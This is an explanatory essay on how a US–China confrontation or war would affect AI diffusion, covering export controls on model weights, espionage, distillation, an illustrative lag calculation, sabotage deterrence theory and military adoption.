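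## What confrontation or war would do to the spread of AI

Hugging Face's staff could turn to GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its weights and no government had blocked the release. In a confrontation, meaning open hostility short of fighting, a government probably would block such a release. By late 2026 both the United States and China had begun to treat AI models as goods to keep from foreigners. In June, according to Lawfare, the American government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, though it later reversed the decision. In October, two Chinese ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the strongest Chinese models.

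### How each channel would change

Fear would give both governments a stronger motive to compete, as American warships did for Japan in 1853. The change would be smaller this time, because China has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Other countries may react more strongly. The day after the American ban on Fable 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to American policy, but models take longer than a day or two to build, so the ban may have affected how they were advertised more than how they were developed.

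Espionage would increase too. In "Lock Down the Labs," part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that China would eventually devote billions of dollars and thousands of people to infiltrating American AI projects. More attempts would not necessarily mean more successes, because companies worried about spying also vet their staff and restrict access to information.

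Allies would probably share more technology with each other, as Britain did when it gave the United States the magnetron. In June 2026 the State Department expanded Pax Silica, its project for an American-led bloc in AI and chip supply. But Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes American export controls as erratic, with officials deciding on access to advanced models as they go along. This may push allies towards open models.

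Open publication would fall, and the Chinese proposal shows how this might happen. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights if the model had taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on some public measure. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had used that much computation, and the largest had used about a fifth as much, though four had more than two trillion weights.

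China's proposed export controls were still a draft on 20 November, although exporters already had to register, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the proposal exempts technology that is already public and makes licensing easier for open-source exports. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can shut off the outflow rather than actually doing so. Cheung and Wang, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), expect it to let basic models out freely, review frontier ones and keep the most sensitive at home. Companies have already begun to share less. Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms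 scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

If China did stop publishing weights, other countries would lose the most. Chinese developers could still share models with one another, so the gap between China and the American frontier might not change. A ministry in Brazil or a start-up in California would have to make do with the models already released.

Sales would fall as well. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, and export rules cover the best chips, so much of the remaining trade relies on smuggling and fraudulent accounts. Stricter enforcement would also deprive Chinese developers of American models, which Anthropic says they use to speed up their own AI research.

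Fewer researchers would move by choice, but a confrontation could drive some out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect Chinese nationals to make up a large fraction of the top researchers in any American government project to build advanced AI. If Washington excluded them, it might send their tacit knowledge to China, as it did with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The American government accused him in 1950 of being a communist, kept him in the country for five years, and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

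China also tries to keep its experts. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators had the deal undone. The October proposal would require a licence for such sales.

### Where the historical parallel is weak

Stolen model weights would be much quicker to copy than the bomber Tupolev's engineers had to reproduce. A government could therefore close nearly every channel through which AI spreads and still lose its lead through one theft.

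Delays also do more harm when a field moves quickly. A wait as long as the 500 days for German chemistry journals in 1917 would span several generations of AI models in 2026.

American and Chinese developers are also working towards the same goals in parallel, as the superpowers did with satellites, so Chinese models would keep improving even if every channel were closed. If AI models come to do much of the research on their successors, as dynamos could not, a small lead might grow by itself. That possibility makes the adoption lags of older technologies a poor guide to the spread of AI.

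### An illustrative calculation

The four-part division of time from the start of this reference allows a rough estimate of what closing the channels would do. The first three parts (learning, deciding and acquiring) add up to the lag:

lag = learning and deciding + W × (1 - open share - stolen share) / speed

W is the number of months a follower would need to match a given model without outside help. The open share is the part of that work it gets through publication and commerce, and the stolen share is the part it gets from spies. Speed is how fast the follower's own research goes compared with today. The calculation depends on these assumptions, and only the four-month figure comes from a measurement.

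1. China's lag is now four months. Epoch AI measured this for open models, most of the best of which are Chinese.
2. Learning and deciding take one month of the four. In a confrontation, secrecy slows the learning and fear speeds up the decision by the same amount, so they still take one.
3. Open and commercial channels, including distillation, now supply three quarters of the work, and theft supplies none. W must then be 12, because a quarter of 12 is the remaining three months.
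4. A confrontation closes those channels completely.
5. A finished model takes one month to steal and install.

| Case | Calculation | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Channels open | 1 + 12 × 0.25 | 4 |
| Channels closed, no theft | 1 + 12 | 13 |
| Closed, but spies supply half the work | 1 + 12 × 0.5 | 7 |
| Closed, but better domestic research cuts W to 8 | 1 + 8 | 9 |
| Closed, and a shortage of chips halves research speed | 1 + 12 / 0.5 | 25 |
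| Closed, half speed, and spies supply half the work | 1 + 12 × 0.5 / 0.5 | 13 |
| Closed, but spies steal the finished weights | 1 + 1 | 2 |

Closing the channels could thus leave China between two months and two years behind. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the open channels supply three-quarters of the work today, a share nobody has measured. If they supply only half, W is 6 and closing them without theft gives a lag of seven months instead of thirteen. The formula also covers only one model. A follower that kept working at half the leader's pace would lose another six months of progress every year.

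Others have reached similar figures using different methods. Anthropic thinks that closing off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. Cheung and Wang cite leading Chinese AI founders who say the shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind. None of these is independent confirmation, because the table's inputs are invented, Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, and founders who want more chips have reason to stress the shortage.

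### Fast followers

AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to build and keep a large lead, because China has become an aggressive fast follower that trails by months at a fraction of the cost. The record since 2022 supports this. If chip controls, secrecy and a sixteenfold advantage in computing power have given the United States a lead of only about half a year, more secrecy may not extend it much.

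But this record comes from a period when followers could query the leader's models and rent its chips, so it can't show how fast AI would spread without that access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits export controls with helping to create a seven-month American lead, and warns that the government's decision to sell China powerful chips could add two to three years' worth of growth to China's computing power in 2026 alone. The newer defences against distillation and the November rule on rented chips will provide a better test of how AI spreads when access is restricted.

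### Secrecy, chips and AI that does research

Aschenbrenner thinks a state could preserve a lead if it kept its methods secret. He estimated that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Methods that stay secret for a number of years are then worth

10^(0.5 × years)

times as much computing power. Two years of secrets are worth a factor of 10, but six months are worth only 1.8. He believes companies can keep such secrets because perhaps only dozens of people at each one need to know the details of a breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms, he points out, protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

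Aschenbrenner's example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite could probably sustain a nuclear chain reaction and reluctantly agreed not to publish. The next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly. With no published result to check against, he concluded that it would not work. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path. Historians disagree about this, partly because another German physicist soon suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement. Still, the case suggests that secrecy can prolong a rival's mistake.

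He also argues that if AI models can do AI research, progress may accelerate until a side that is only months ahead has superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, while its rival has roughly human-level systems. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years at that point with the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people.

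Iraq's army was also badly trained, so technology probably doesn't explain the whole result. Someone also has to build the weapons that a superintelligence designs. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The paper warns that defenders might not adapt their deterrent fast enough against an AI-equipped enemy, but an attacker who needs new hardware may face similar delays, though one using cyberattacks would not.

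The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default, but they are only months ahead. He also said they would lose their lead if they didn't protect their secrets, so the small gap doesn't refute him. The best-documented leak has been distillation, which doesn't require spying. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts were better on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser chip controls went against the lock-down he expected.

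Anthropic says that models increasingly help to build their successors, so an advantage in computing power compounds. This is a forecast from a company that wants tighter controls. So far followers have also benefited, by using American models in their own research. A confrontation would cut off their access just as the models became more valuable, so Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger in a confrontation than in peacetime. If AI doubled the leader's pace, the 13-month lag in the table would represent 26 months of progress at today's rate.

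### Sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let anyone reach that point. A state close to superintelligence would threaten the others whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

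"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its cooling or power systems through computer networks. If these failed, it might bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. The paper argues that protecting data centres is impractical. Burying a large one would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, cost up to several hundred billion dollars and still leave it open to insiders and hackers.

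Secret sabotage has precedents. Stuxnet, a computer program, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a program called fast16 that corrupted scientific work five years before Stuxnet. The escalation ladder also includes stealing model weights, so an operation meant to slow a rival could also spread the rival's AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that AI may make projects much harder to infiltrate or hack. Only the threat of missiles would then be left, and that would be dangerously unstable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worth attempting only if the prize exceeds

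V* = (I + (1 - π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before he can retaliate, D is the damage if he does, and I is the cost of acting. Suppose that D is 100 and I is negligible. If π is 0.5, the prize must exceed 100. If the enemy can reliably hit back and π is only 0.1, it must exceed 900, so both sides wait. The paper argues that a state that loses the race to human-level AI has no such second strike, and that waiting is therefore not safe.

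Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that sabotage comes before the project succeeds, so nobody needs to retaliate afterwards. Their argument then depends on whether rivals can tell in time that a project is close to success. In 2026 that looks doubtful, because leading companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run, but this is weak evidence that none has, since training runs often go wrong by themselves and a victim might not notice. Still, the theory suggests a problem with Anthropic's proposal, because a two-year lead that Washington openly sought might provoke an attack.

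### Slow use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's largest effects will take decades whoever leads, because people and institutions adopt technology slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, making products with it and adopting those products, and he sees a big gap between models and products. This fits the history of electricity, and it means the fourth part of diffusion, wide use, could matter more than the other three.

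Suppose the leader needs 36 months to bring a new model into wide military use. A follower that gets an equal model 13 months later but needs only 18 months to spread it will finish in month 31, five months ahead. These numbers are invented too, but Japan did overtake Britain in the use of aircraft carriers, which Britain had first.

Sullivan replies in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that armed forces adopt AI faster than hospitals or companies do, an exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Even a small advantage matters against a rival, taxpayers and civilians bear most of the consequences of failure, and secrecy hides mistakes. He reports that AI raised the number of targets the Israeli military identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies. Anthropic goes further and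 claims that a regime could field a new model's military abilities in weeks.

Sullivan's examples show that armed forces deploy AI quickly, but not that it works, and he says outsiders can't tell how accurate the Israeli systems are. The American drone programmes that Steckler examined gave units equipment that they then failed to use well. Paul Scharre said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. A confrontation would probably speed up deployment more than skilled use, as the threat of one already has.

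### Great-power wars and smaller ones

Fighting between the United States and China, unlike a confrontation, could cut off the supply of most of the world's advanced chips, which come from Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Nvidia relies on Taiwanese factories. A war that closed them would leave the United States with a large stock of installed chips and little prospect of adding to it, while Huawei's factories on the mainland might keep working. This would shrink the American lead for reasons unrelated to the spread of AI.

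Smaller wars leave open most of the channels through which AI spreads. Russia has kept getting Nvidia's small computers for its drones through dealers, and anyone fighting in Ukraine or the Gulf can download the same open models as before. Kempkey and colleagues may well be right that such wars speed the spread of military AI, but these wars are poor evidence of what would happen if the two leading AI powers fought each other.

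A great-power war would also probably speed the spread of weapons software, but it would slow the spread of frontier models unless somebody stole their weights. The software that steers a drone to its target runs on a small computer inside the drone, so an enemy may recover it from a wreck unless its makers encrypted it, and an ally may receive it with the weapon. A frontier model stays in a data centre far from the fighting, so an enemy could not recover it from the battlefield, and war would close most of the peaceful ways of getting it.

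The distinction doesn't hold in cyberwar, where a frontier model can itself be the weapon. Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest there, since software needs no factory or supply line. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The hackers would still have that model if the United States and China went to war.
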